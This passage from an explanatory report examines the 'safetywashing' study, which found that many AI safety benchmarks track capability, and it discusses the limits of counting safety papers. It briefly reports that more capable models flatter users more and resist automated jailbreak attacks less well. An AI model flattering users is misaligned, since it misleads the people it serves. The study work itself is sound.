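where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models in places 1 to 5 on capability come 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 5th and 4th on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
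|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
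| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks follow capability too closely. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on one of these benchmarks and present it as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing". The negative correlations show that greater capability doesn't make a model safer in every way. The more capable models were more likely to flatter users and contained more information that could help an attacker.

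Ren and colleagues also suggest three reasons why capability research gets called safety research: work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher often gets the label automatically, companies want to look responsible, and some grants favour safety. All three could raise a count of safety papers based on abstracts, because authors choose how to describe their work.

Supporters of alignment research argue that a system's capability is different from how well people can direct it. A model might keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, so alignment needs attention even if it usually improves along with capability. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist in more capable models, the current benchmarks don't measure them. This is a strong criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether the research is useful.

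A correlation across different models also doesn't show that a particular technique fails. Researchers can test a technique by comparing one model's safety before and after applying it, which holds most of the model's capability constant. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work, but note that researchers have often abandoned such controls once a benchmark became popular.

The deeper disagreement is about what would happen without the extra research. Ren and colleagues think that if companies will improve a property anyway because customers want it, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. Someone who doubts that companies will do enough could reasonably keep working on the same property and call it safety.

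Their result can't show what fraction of safety papers are really about capability, because they tested benchmarks, not papers. They also left out research on making models more transparent, so the correlations provide little evidence about interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might rank differently.

Alignment training and scalable oversight are the topics most open to this criticism, and together they account for 621 of the 2,328 safety papers. Excluding all of them would lower safety's share of the conference papers since 2019 from 4.2% to 3.1%. Each safety paper in the conference study also has a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it, so an analyst could recalculate the yearly shares with a stricter cut-off to check whether borderline papers account for the recent rise.
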